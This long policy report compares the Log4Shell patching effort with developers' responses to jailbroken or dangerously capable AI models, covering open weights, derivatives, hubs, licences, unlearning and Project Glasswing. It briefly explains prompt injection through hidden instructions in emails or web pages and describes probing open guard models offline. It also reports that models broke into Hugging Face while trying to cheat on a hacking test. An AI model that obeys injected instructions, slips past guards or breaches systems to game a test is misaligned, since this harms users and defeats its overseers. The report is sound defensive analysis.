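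Inventories still have gaps. Foojay's *Java4Shell* (2026) examines a flaw in Java itself that became public on 17 November 2026. To learn whether they are exposed, owners must check which build of Java they run, whether it contains the faulty code, whether their processor uses that code, and whether an attacker's data can reach it. The usual scanners can detect only the first one or two of these, and owners have to check the rest by hand. Inventories built from a program's declared libraries barely cover the Java installation underneath. An inventory can therefore greatly shorten the search, but an owner who finds nothing in it may still be vulnerable.

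### How much vulnerable Log4j remains

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" in July 2022, meaning attackers would keep finding vulnerable copies for years. The evidence since then comes mostly from security companies, which measure different things.

Sonatype counts downloads from Maven Central. SC Media's *vulnerable instances of log4j still being used nearly 3 years later* gives Sonatype's figures for 2022 and 2024, and Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) adds the latest. ITPro's *Log4j* reports a Veracode study of 38,278 applications that used Log4j, and ITPro's *What is the Log4Shell vulnerability?* reports data on applications from Contrast Security, which monitors software as it runs.

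| Period | Vulnerable share | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 40% | Log4j downloads |
| About December 2023 | 2.8% | Applications using Log4j that had the original Log4Shell flaw, among those Veracode examined |
| 2024 | 13% | Log4j downloads, though SC Media describes them as installations |
| Late 2024 | 12% | Java applications using a vulnerable Log4j build, according to Contrast Security |
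| 2025 | 13% | Nearly 300 million Log4j downloads |

The share of vulnerable downloads fell by two-thirds between 2022 and 2024 and then stopped falling. In 2025 there were roughly 40 million vulnerable downloads, and their share of all downloads ranged from 8% in Brazil and France to 28% in China and 29% in India.

None of these figures measures the share of the world's servers that an attacker could take over. Download counts include repeat downloads, so a company that rebuilds one old product every night may be counted hundreds of times, while a server that nobody has touched since 2021 isn't counted at all. The two studies of applications covered different companies' software, and Contrast's "vulnerable" builds may include some with only the later, less serious flaws, so comparing the two doesn't show that the problem quadrupled in 2024.

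Attackers still find vulnerable copies of Log4j. In June 2025, more than three years after Apache released its patch, a Russian software developer noticed suspicious activity on its network and called in Kaspersky, a security company. Kaspersky ICS CERT's *Supply chain attack* (2026) reports that a group called BO Team had taken over nearly all of the developer's key systems, including the server that signs its software to prove it is genuine. The Hacker News' *BO Team Exploits Log4Shell in VMware vCenter, Compromises Russian Firm's Code-Signing Server* (2026) reports that the group exploited Log4Shell in a VMware product for managing virtual machines. The intruders could have used the signing server to send malicious software to the developer's customers, but the investigators appear to have stopped them in time.

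Sonatype blames the persistence of vulnerable versions mostly on ordinary habits. Teams copy old build files into new projects, nobody is responsible for packages that come inside other packages, and managers reward new features more than maintenance. About 95% of all the vulnerable components that people downloaded already had a safer version. Most of these people presumably want to be secure, but they often don't update when it takes work.

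### What a developer can do about each kind of copy

The developer of an AI model has more control over some copies than Apache ever had over Log4j, and less over others.

| Copy | Can the developer see it? | Can the developer change it? | Can the developer switch it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated version that a customer has pinned | Yes, from its own records or a cloud partner's | Yes, although customers expect the weights to stay the same | Yes, by retiring the version |
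| Closed model on a customer's machines | It knows the customer, but perhaps not every running copy | Only if the customer installs an update | Only if it built in an expiry date or remote control |
| Downloaded open weights | It can see download counts, but not who runs the model | No | No |
| Fine-tuned or compressed derivative | Only if someone publishes it and names the original | No | No |

Pinned versions are the easiest to repair, because the developer can protect them with a stricter classifier without changing the weights. If only new weights will fix the problem, the developer has to make customers move to a new version, but it knows which accounts still use the old one.

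Users of the Java library Commons Lang kept downloading a vulnerable version after a fix came out, when upgrading was hard and nobody forced them to do it. The fix for the flaw in the old version 2.6 was released in July 2025, but only in the newer 3.x series, and switching to that series means rewriting a lot of code. In the next few months, Sonatype counted more than 155 million downloads of the vulnerable version, 99.88% of the component's total. A model developer can avoid this by repairing the version customers have pinned, where possible. Otherwise it should set a retirement date, with less notice for a more severe jailbreak, and publish a list of the differences customers need to test.

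A closed model on a customer's own machines is more like ordinary business software. The contract can require the customer to install urgent updates within a set time and confirm that it has. The developer could also make the model stop working unless it receives a new licence key every few months. Customers who keep a model on site for secrecy may refuse to let it contact the developer, but their staff could enter the key by hand. A hospital that missed a renewal could lose a system it depends on, so the developer should agree on a grace period for such customers before an emergency.

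### Superseded models that people still download

Once people have downloaded open weights, the developer can only guess who uses them. Most of the evidence on their use comes from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models there between June 2020 and August 2025. It counted at most one download of a model per user per day, and models from before 2023 still accounted for a disproportionate share.

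The researchers attribute these downloads to outdated software that fetches old models without really using them. For instance, the developers of vLLM, a program for running language models, set up automatic tests that downloaded OPT-125M, a small model that few people used for anything else. The researchers therefore based their measures of popularity on downloads within a year of a model's creation.

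This filter makes sense for studying which models are popular, but it could exclude the people who most need a safety notice. It would drop a clinic that had relied on the same 2022 model for three years, along with the automatic tests. Downloads can also understate use, because a company can download a model once and run it on a thousand servers, or pass it on without using Hugging Face again. As with Log4j, the download figures show that old versions are still being downloaded, but not how many people depend on them.

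### Derivatives and their family trees

Many holders never use the developer's original files. They may fine-tune the model for a particular job or quantize it, storing its weights less precisely so it runs on cheaper hardware. Others merge several models into one or publish an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. By July 2025 Hugging Face listed about 1.86 million models, and *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) counts 3.02 million recorded links between a parent model and a derivative.

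*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the families these links form. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 derivatives over five generations. People had made 18 of them directly from IBM's model, five by fine-tuning and 13 by quantizing. None of the 146 would change if IBM published a safer Granite.

Updating a derivative model can also take more work than updating a package that contains Log4j. A package maintainer often only has to change a version number, rebuild and test. Someone who quantized a model can repeat the compression on the new weights, which is about as simple. But someone who fine-tuned it has to repeat the training, and they may no longer have the data or the money. If they fine-tuned it for a narrow purpose, they also have to check that the retrained model still works for that purpose.

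The developer should at least contact the people whose models have many descendants. In the Granite family, only two of the 18 direct derivatives had derivatives of their own, so the other 128 models all descended from those two. If the maintainers of those two could be persuaded to update, most of the family could then update too, although everyone further down would still have to act. Google did something similar for Log4j when it listed 500 affected packages that many others relied on, so that people could fix those first.

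Organisations that repackage models are another good place to start. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, an online group, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of models less than a year old in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Such groups publish other companies' models in convenient formats, so a replacement posted only on the developer's own page will miss many users. Their popularity also makes them attractive targets, because an attacker who took over a trusted repackager's account could send a sabotaged model to all its users, as BO Team might have done with the Russian company's software.

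A model inventory, similar to an SBOM, could help deployers find affected copies. It would record the model each product uses, the original that model came from, any changes made to it and the safeguards around it. But people who publish derivatives often document them poorly. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's description is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derivatives have descriptions that show signs of being generated automatically. A deployer may not be able to tell from such a description which version of the original the derivative was built from.

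Researchers are also working on ways to recover a model's ancestry without relying on what its publisher wrote. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) describes a method that assumes every model in the family is available for study. This is unrealistic for models in general use, since a company may fine-tune a model privately and publish only a later version. Even a perfect family tree would not show which derivatives a jailbreak works on, because fine-tuning can strengthen or weaken a refusal, so somebody has to try the jailbreak on each one.

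### Who suffers if nobody installs the update

Better records, easier updates and more staff could reduce the difficulties described so far. The holder's motive is a harder problem. People who ran Log4j wanted the patch because the flaw put them in danger. But for a holder who wants to break into computers or make a weapon, an update that restores a model's refusals makes the model less useful, and the harm from not updating falls on other people.

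Someone who holds a copy of the model can remove its safeguards without a jailbreak, so a release that fixes a jailbreak blocks a method that a determined attacker was not using.

This difference also makes partial success less valuable for models. Once owners patch 90% of the servers that run Log4j, attackers can no longer use Log4Shell against those servers. But if holders replace 90% of the copies of a dangerous model, an attacker with one of the remaining copies can duplicate it and still threaten everyone. The number of updated copies is therefore a poor measure of how much safer the public is from serious misuse.

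A safer default version of a model can prevent some harm, even though it cannot stop a capable attacker. People who ask for dangerous help on impulse will probably use whichever version is easiest to get, and some will give up if it refuses. A safer default therefore matters more when misuse takes little planning.

Many holders fall in between. A small company that uses an old open-weight model to summarise invoices does not want to help criminals, but it gains little from an update that protects strangers. Sonatype's figures show that many people put off updates even when their own systems are at risk. They would probably be no quicker to install one that mainly protects someone else.

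### Where an update really does work like a patch

A deployer that offers an open-weight model to the public is often in nearly the same position as someone running Log4j. Suppose a school runs a homework assistant on its own servers, and a pupil finds a prompt that makes it give instructions for self-harm. The pupil does not control the weights, and the school wants the prompt to stop working, so a replacement model or a new filter protects pupils as soon as the school installs it.

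The comparison with Log4Shell is closest when an attack uses a model to harm its own user. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page or an email. The model may follow them and send the user's private files to a stranger. Attackers also exploited Log4Shell by sending text to the vulnerable software. In both cases, whoever holds the copy is the victim and so has a strong reason to install a fix.

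Developers can therefore reuse much more of the Log4Shell response against prompt injections than against requests for dangerous help. They should warn everyone who holds a copy, recommend stopgaps, such as cutting off the model's access to private files, and publish a repaired version for others to build on. Regulators can press businesses that leave customers exposed, as the Federal Trade Commission did over Log4j. Some copies would still go unrepaired for a long time, for all the reasons that some copies of Log4j did.

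A single weakness can belong in both groups. A jailbreak that gets a model to ignore its developer's rules may also help an attacker who hides instructions in an email. A developer should not dismiss a repair that protects people who run the model honestly just because criminals will ignore it.

### Making the repaired version easy to adopt

A replacement release is the basic remedy for honest holders. The developer should change as little as possible beyond the fix, so that deployers do not have to choose between safety and a working product. It should also publish the common compressed versions on the same day, because people whose hardware cannot run the full model would otherwise have to wait for someone else to make them.

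Software that downloads models could fetch the newest safe version by default, as many JavaScript projects do with packages. This would reach deployers who never read notices, but it could suddenly change a product's behaviour and would quickly spread a bad release. A sensible compromise is to install minor safety updates automatically on test systems and require a person to approve them before they are installed on products in use.

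A guard model, which is a safety classifier that a deployer runs alongside the main model, avoids some of the trouble with derivatives. Since it does not depend on the main model's weights, the developer can publish one updated guard for the original model and all its derivatives. A hospital that had fine-tuned Granite could install the guard the same day and keep its fine-tuned version.

Guard models use extra computing power, and someone who wants dangerous answers will not install one. An attacker can also download an open guard model, try thousands of prompts against it in private, and find one that gets past it before the deployer sees any suspicious requests. A deployer can make this harder by adding its own rules or limiting how often each user can try.

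A hub can ask people to log in and leave contact details before they download a model, so that the developer knows where to send notices. Apache had no such list of Log4j users. A hub's list will miss anyone who gets the model from a friend or a repackager, and some people will give false details. Hubs should therefore also put a warning on the model's page and on the page of every recorded derivative, in a form that inventory software can read. A deployer's software could then alert its staff without anyone visiting the page.

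### What hubs, hosting providers and licences can do

A hub can stop new downloads by delisting a model, or removing its page and files. Sonatype recommends that companies do something similar in their internal software stores by blocking vulnerable versions and allowing exceptions only if someone takes responsibility for them and sets an end date. Such a block works well because the company controls the store and its staff want to avoid the flaw.

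A public hub has less control. Runway, which had hosted the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Hugging Face, removed it in August 2024, and other people put copies back. In Longpre and colleagues' rankings of models created on the site in the following year, one copy came second and another, labelled an archive, came fifth. Together they had 3.5% of downloads, more than the 2.8% for DeepSeek-R1, which came first. The case shows that a publisher achieves little by removing its own files when a model is popular. It doesn't test a determined ban, because people mostly wanted the model for harmless reasons and Hugging Face did not try to keep it off the site.

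Delisting can also break software that loads the model directly from the hub, and may remove documentation that honest holders need. For most jailbreaks, a hub should mark the old version as superseded and direct people to the new one. Removal makes more sense soon after release, when few people have copies, or for a derivative whose publisher advertises it for crime. Even then, removal can at best limit further spread.

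Companies that host open-weight models for customers can replace a model, add a guard and watch for misuse, much as the original developer could if it ran the service. Their role may grow as models get larger. The average downloaded model was 17 times as large in 2025 as in 2020, and large models need expensive computers. But the use of quantization, which lets people run larger models on their own equipment, rose fivefold over the same period. An attacker can also rent computers without telling the provider what will run on them. The provider could look for dangerous models only by inspecting customers' private work, which would be hard to justify for an ordinary jailbreak.

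Licences can require deployers to install safety updates and pass the same terms on to anyone who receives a derivative. Companies with lawyers will often comply, but the terms tend to get lost. Laufer and colleagues examined 320,065 recorded links between parent models and their derivatives and found that the licence had changed in nearly 48,000 (about 15%), usually from a restrictive licence to a permissive one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, restricts certain uses and requires people to include the agreement with any derivative, but publishers of derivatives most often replaced it with licences that have no such terms.

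Some of these changes may break the original agreement, though the researchers did not check each case. A deployer who downloads such a derivative in good faith may never learn that they were supposed to install updates. Developers could ask hubs to check for a missing licence when someone uploads a derivative and names its parent. A licence will not restrain anyone willing to commit a serious crime.

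### Measures that have to come before release

The most useful measures against a holder who means harm are those a developer takes before publishing the weights. One is to filter the most dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and an attacker gains less by removing the model's refusals. The filtering has to apply from the start of training, because teaching a model to withhold something it has already learned only adds another safeguard that an attacker could remove.

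Filtering training data works better for some subjects than for others. A developer can leave out specialised papers on making viruses more dangerous without much harming a model's general usefulness. Knowledge of hacking is harder to remove, because a model that can repair software has learned much of what it needs to attack it. Someone who holds a copy of a model can also supply the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the model on it or including documents in a prompt. This takes effort and some expertise, so filtering is more likely to stop a novice than a well-funded group.

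The developer can also test how much an attacker would gain if every safeguard failed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the gain is very small, a later jailbreak of the open model would embarrass the developer and perhaps cause problems for deployers, but it would not be a public emergency. If the gain is large, no later update will make up for having released the weights.

The developer could also offer the model as a hosted service for several months before publishing the weights. It would see what people use the model for, and outsiders might discover abilities that its own tests missed. If they found something serious, the developer could still withdraw the model. But a period without jailbreaks would be only weak evidence in favour of release, because the classifiers on the hosted service will not protect downloaded copies. The developer needs to learn how dangerous the model is without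 those classifiers.

If a developer delays or withholds the weights, smaller companies and researchers have to wait for a model they can run and alter themselves, and a rival might release a similar one first. Delay is easiest to defend for models that are clearly more dangerous than anything already available for download, because withholding a model protects people only if its release would give attackers new options.

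### The case for open weights

Open weights also allow some repairs that a closed model does not. Researchers can examine a model's internal calculations, look for the cause of a failure and test a fix without asking the developer. PatchBench, for example, needed open weights to test its repairs. Nobody can read weights as they would read Log4j's code, so inspecting them means running experiments, which takes skill. Outsiders with that skill can still do more with open weights than with a hosted model, where the developer decides who gets deeper access.

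People who hold copies of a model can also repair it after its developer closes or loses interest. A hospital or university, for example, can add a guard or retrain the model and share the result. Users of a hosted model can't do this once the company retires it.

The shutdown of Fable 5 in June 2026 is a strong argument for open weights. No single order could have cut British hospitals or cyber defenders off from a model they already had on their own machines. That protection matters to a country that does not want its public services to depend on decisions in Washington, even if the jailbreak was minor.

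The same independence protects criminals, since an order can't reach their copies any more than it can reach a hospital's. If a model adds little to what attackers can already do, the benefits of open release probably outweigh the harm from misuse. But a developer that openly released a model with hacking skills like Fable 5's would give up its only quick response to a serious discovery.

An organisation can get some of the benefit even if not every powerful model is open. It could use a hosted model for most work and keep a less capable open-weight model installed as a fallback, tested on the tasks that must not be interrupted. It would then have to keep its copy up to date and record where it is running before the next urgent notice arrives.

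## Responding when the finding is a capability

Repairing a jailbreak does not change what a model is able to do, even when honest holders of the model install the repair. Sometimes a developer learns that a model already in use has a previously unknown dangerous capability. The model is working as built, so there is no fault to fix. The developer has to decide who may keep using the capability, whether further training can remove it, and how to protect whatever it threatens.

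### How a capability comes to light after release

O'Brien and colleagues explained in 2023 why tests before release miss some capabilities. Testers cannot try every use of a model, and people keep finding ways to get more out of it. Users can find a better way to phrase a task, connect the model to new tools, or write a program that makes it plan a long job and carry it out step by step. The model can then do things it could not do in the tests, even though its weights have not changed.

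In one hypothetical example, a company raises its hourly cap on prompts to a model. Programs that run the model as an automated agent used to reach the cap and stop a few minutes into each hour. Now they can keep working, and startups sell them to the public. Journalists later find people using these agents to destabilise a small country's government. Tests of the model alone would not have revealed the danger, because it came from the higher cap and other people's software. A developer that monitors how people use its model has a chance of noticing such misuse before journalists do.

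A better tool can also make a released model more capable. In May 2026 Anthropic began offering some customers the software that it and its partners had used with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released. The software has Claude map a program's code, start several helpers to search for flaws, and sort the results. Anthropic wanted customers to get more out of the models already on sale, so those models could become better at finding flaws without retraining. A developer should repeat its tests on released models whenever a tool like this appears.

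New tests also produce surprises. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. They combined at least three previously unknown flaws in OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when OpenAI reported this in late July. The break-in is harder to dismiss than the expert opinions and benchmark scores that had already suggested leading models could carry out such an attack.

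### Two early proposals

In 2023, O'Brien and several co-authors proposed that developers prepare for such discoveries with "deployment corrections", the emergency restrictions described earlier. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system for reporting them, based loosely on the one for software flaws. The paper uses "dual-use" for capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders.

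| | Deployment corrections (2023) | Coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Who finds the danger | The developer's monitoring team, from its own data and outside sources | Developers, independent researchers and other "finders" |
| Who receives the report | The company's head of information security | A coordinator inside the US government |
| Who responds | The developer, by restricting or withdrawing the model | "Defenders", mainly government agencies responsible for a particular kind of threat, along with companies |
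| Who else hears about it | Customers, relevant agencies and other developers | The public, after defenders have had time to prepare |

Developers have since adopted much of the first proposal, including usage limits, fallback models and teams that watch for incidents. The proposal also anticipated two problems that remain. A company that withdraws a model may lose business to a less careful competitor, and none of the restrictions work on open weights. When Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, its developer took the most drastic step on the proposal's list, but only because the government ordered it to.

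The second proposal has made less progress. O'Brien and colleagues wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the reporting duties set by a 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. His order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), revived part of the idea. Developers may ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model", meaning that its hacking skills pass a threshold in a classified test. The director of the National Security Agency decides. Developers may also give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners.

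This arrangement is voluntary, and the order says it does not authorise any licensing requirement. It is also much narrower than the 2024 proposal, which covered biology and other fields and accepted reports from outsiders. A researcher could not use the new framework to report that a released model can help design a virus.

### Safeguards, vetted users, retraining and withdrawal

The quickest response is usually to strengthen the safeguards, since most users can then keep the model. But someone may get past them, so the developer has to judge whether it could tolerate that. In *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update published on 22 May, Anthropic wrote that no developer, itself included, had safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos Preview. Eighteen days later it released Fable 5 to the public behind new classifiers. The classifiers held up well in testing, but a judgement that can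 change so quickly depends heavily on the developer's confidence in its own work. Outside testers should check that judgement before release.

Limiting the capability to vetted users keeps it available for defence. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, for example, lets security professionals use its models without some of the usual blocks. Anthropic has to check who these users are and watch for misuse. An amateur researcher may also find it harder to prove good intentions than an employee of a large firm.

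A developer can sometimes share the results of a capability without sharing the model. SecurityWeek reports that Claude Security, a product that scans customers' code, now uses Mythos 5 and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but does not give customers access to the model. The service is meant for code the customer owns. Anthropic needs to enforce that condition, because an attacker could submit someone else's open-source program and receive a list of ways to attack it.

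The evidence that unlearning permanently removes knowledge from a model is poor, although this kind of further training sounds like the closest equivalent to deleting the lookup code from Log4j. In 2024, Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger applied several unlearning methods to a set of facts, retrained the models on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. If the knowledge had gone, relearning some facts should not have brought back the others. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge.

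That study is two years old, and newer methods may do better. It also assumes an attacker who can retrain the model, which users of a hosted model cannot do unless the developer lets them. Unlearning may therefore be a useful extra safeguard for a hosted model, but a developer should not rely on it to make open weights safe. To check whether unlearning has worked, the developer should try to train the skill back in, because a model that fails to answer questions may still have the knowledge.

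Withdrawing a hosted model takes the dangerous capability away from all its users at once, along with everything else the model does for them. This makes sense if the capability could cause severe harm, the safeguards are weak and attackers have nothing comparable. Holding a model back before anyone depends on it, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is much less disruptive.

All these measures control the use of only one company's model. Protecting the target works against every attacker, because once the owner installs the fix for a software flaw, no model can exploit that flaw there. But this protection takes months, so the developer has to restrict the capability in the meantime.

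### Project Glasswing

Anthropic combined the two approaches in Project Glasswing. On 7 April 2026, it announced that its model Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people (Anthropic, 2026). The company kept the model from the public and gave it to organisations whose software many others depend on, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. They were meant to use it to find and fix flaws in their own products before attackers had a similar model.

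By 22 May, the roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 suspected flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By late May, people, mostly from six outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of those. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and that 1,094 of the real ones were high or critical. The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it overrated the severity of about three in ten of the real ones.

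One of the real vulnerabilities was in wolfSSL, a library that billions of devices use to secure their connections. An attacker could have forged the certificates that prove a website is genuine, so a fake bank site would have looked legitimate to visitors. The maintainers have since patched it.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He also objected that almost none of the flaws had a patch and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures they could not check. His point about patches has held up much better than his first objection, which is the weakest of the three. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated multi-step attacks, and Mozilla's results also suggest that it is better at finding flaws. But weaker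 models can find many of the simpler flaws, as Anthropic acknowledges.

### Why most of the flaws remain unpatched

In May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. Anthropic pointed out that many of the reports were recent. Anthropic (2026) has since published a dashboard, which gives these figures for flaws of every severity on 2 November:

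| Stage | Number of findings |
|---|---|
| Suspected by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers of 680 projects | 5,087, including 3,225 sent without the firms' review |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The first row includes every unchecked crash or suspected flaw, so it greatly overstates the number of known flaws. The last two stages are more informative. Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws, compared with 14% in May, although the May figure covers only the more serious ones. They had fixed several hundred more over five months, but the number of flaws Anthropic reported had grown about as fast.

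Finding a flaw is now easier than the work that follows. Someone must reproduce the flaw, check whether a fix already exists and write a report. The maintainers must then design and test a patch, which took them two weeks on average for a serious flaw. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

According to *Anthropic Fast-Tracks AI Bug Reports to OSS Maintainers* (Kovacs, 2026), Anthropic began sending unreviewed reports in October to open-source projects that asked for them. This removes a delay at Anthropic but leaves maintainers to check the reports. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) examined 34 published reports to the project behind curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. The maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were of low severity, and had not yet assessed the other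 nine. Curl is one project with its own standards, but these results suggest that the 94% accuracy in the firms' reviews may not hold for unreviewed reports.

VulnCheck, which tracks vulnerabilities for its customers, also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic's work and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. The low number is also what a successful programme would produce, since the aim was to fix flaws before attackers used them. The figure can't settle the argument either way, and it leaves out the thousands of flaws that have no public record yet. (VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes, from Anthropic's public ledger. The ledger reveals details only after a flaw's disclosure period ends, which may explain why the dashboard's count is higher.)

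OpenAI has put more of the effort into repairs. It says that in its Patch the Planet programme, security engineers check findings before maintainers see them, then help write and test the patches. Trail of Bits' *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reports that the company's engineers, using GPT-5.5-Cyber and other models, found hundreds of bugs in the first week. They submitted 64 proposed code changes and 51 written reports across 19 projects. Maintainers still have to review the proposed changes, but that is often quicker than writing them.

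Companies that own their code can also move faster than volunteers. Anthropic's customers used Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in the first three weeks of Claude Security, partly because they did not have to coordinate with anyone else. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* reports that the company has since set aside $35 million in Claude credits to help secure open-source software. Credits can pay for automated scanning and patching, but not for volunteers to take time off from other jobs to review the results. Anthropic's earlier $4 million in direct donations to open-source security groups was better suited to that problem.

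More patches also mean more work for the people who install them. Epoch AI counted the high- and critical-severity CVEs published by 21 major organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Apache. There were about 1,550 in June 2026 and about 2,500 in July, or about 80 a day. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was roughly 490. Epoch AI attributes part of the increase to AI making flaws easier to find, and possibly part to more people looking for them. The flaws existed before anyone listed them, so a higher count does not mean that software has become less safe.

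Once a patch is released, some owners will take years to install it, as some did with Log4Shell. Even the 629 flaws in the dashboard's last row are fixed only in the maintainers' code. Anthropic therefore also recommends precautions that do not depend on a particular patch, such as safer default settings and a second proof of identity at login. These can stop some attacks that exploit flaws the owner doesn't know about.

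### The clearinghouse in the June 2026 order

When several companies search the same software with similar models, they find many of the same flaws. Anthropic lowered its November totals because many of its findings duplicated one another (*About this dashboard*, 2026). The executive order of 2 June gave the Treasury 30 days to set up the clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The clearinghouse's tasks included coordinating scanning so that organisations did not duplicate each other's work.

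Gold Eagle has no power to make anyone fix a flaw. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reports that the administration had not said which agency would run it or how it would protect sensitive data. Experts interviewed in Geller's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) thought the government's promises were overblown but saw some value in help with deciding what to patch first. That seems the fairest expectation. Someone still has to write each patch, but a clearinghouse can stop several teams from reporting the same flaw to one overworked volunteer.

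Companies may also hesitate to take part in Gold Eagle. *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* (Pape, 2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank reporting its flaws there could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits. Congress could reduce this fear by limiting how regulators and plaintiffs may use such reports, while leaving banks liable for flaws they knew about and ignored.

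### Biological threats have no quick patch

Glasswing worked on software, which its owners can change in days or weeks. If a model can help design a dangerous virus, the target is the human body, and a vaccine takes far longer to develop, test and distribute than a software fix. In 2024, O'Brien and colleagues considered a case like this, in which an improved open-source design tool meaningfully helped its users design pathogens. They suggested that governments track progress in the field and develop countermeasures gradually.

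An early warning can still help. An attacker has to turn a design into a physical virus, and may need to order genetic material from a company that makes it. If those companies learn privately what a model can do, they can improve their screening of orders. Hospitals and health agencies can prepare tests and treatments. None of this protects people as quickly or completely as a software patch, so restrictions on the model have to provide more of the protection, and for longer. A developer should be more willing to withdraw a model over a severe biological capability than over a comparable hacking skill, and much more reluctant to publish its weights.

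### What an announcement tells attackers

Defenders need to hear about a capability to prepare for it, but attackers read the same announcements. Recent flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites, show how little information an attacker may need. Several teams had reported the flaws privately between August and September 2026, one of them through OpenAI's Patch the Planet. *PHP2Shell* (Moussouris, 2026) recounts that one researcher then mentioned that a PHP bug was coming. Engineers at the security company Chainguard used a leading AI model to look for it and found the same bugs that night.

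The embargo collapsed soon afterwards. The flaws' CVE numbers leaked on 20 October, so PHP's maintainers brought their release forward a day. One of the finders then posted a demonstration video by mistake. The next morning Chainguard published the fix more than six hours before the agreed time, because its chief executive believed attackers already had working exploits. The PHP Foundation said it had found no working public exploit and called Chainguard's early release a breach of the embargo.

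A general announcement about a model's abilities reveals much less than a hint about a flaw in a particular program. In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Attackers could have guessed that such flaws existed, and the announcement did not reveal where to look. It may have encouraged some of them to search for flaws with existing models, but it also gave software owners a reason to do so first. A developer can therefore announce the kind of skill it has found and withhold the targets and methods until patches are ready.

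Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the developer's claims, which was part of Schneier's complaint. Anthropic partly addresses this by publishing a hash, a string of characters calculated from the details, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash, but when Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that the company has not changed them since it published the hash. Readers still have to wait for the details to judge whether the flaw was serious.

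### Who receives early access

Restricted access gives an advantage to whoever the developer chooses. Glasswing's first partners included some of the richest companies in the world, while a small software firm with the same kind of flaw had to use weaker models. OpenAI argues that advanced defensive tools "should not be concentrated in the hands of a few". Both companies also compete with some of the businesses that want access, which gives them a reason to refuse businesses that should have it.

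Starting with large companies was still sensible, because a fix in a widely used browser or operating system also protects users outside Glasswing. Their advantage becomes harder to justify the longer it lasts. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that Anthropic was expanding the programme by early June, and the executive order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced models where appropriate. Developers could make the selection fairer by publishing their criteria and letting rejected applicants appeal. They could also offer scans to organisations that do not qualify for the model.

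### When other models catch up

Holding back a model may not keep its capabilities scarce for long. Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview soon. Fable 5, which had the same kind of capability behind safeguards, was released to the public 63 days after the April announcement of Mythos Preview. Software companies customarily get 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes it, so even a prompt maintainer might not have finished before Fable 5's release.

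A short head start can still do lasting good. Mozilla's 271 fixes protect people who update Firefox from attackers using any model, including other companies' models, which safeguards on Claude don't cover. The developer should plan for its lead to last weeks, use that time to secure the software that most people depend on, and pay for repairs as well as searches for vulnerabilities.

The developer should also review its restrictions as other models improve. If anyone can download an open-weight model with the same skill, withholding the original model no longer keeps that skill from attackers, and it leaves some defenders with worse tools than they could have. The developer should then give defenders wider access, even if many of the flaws still have no patch.
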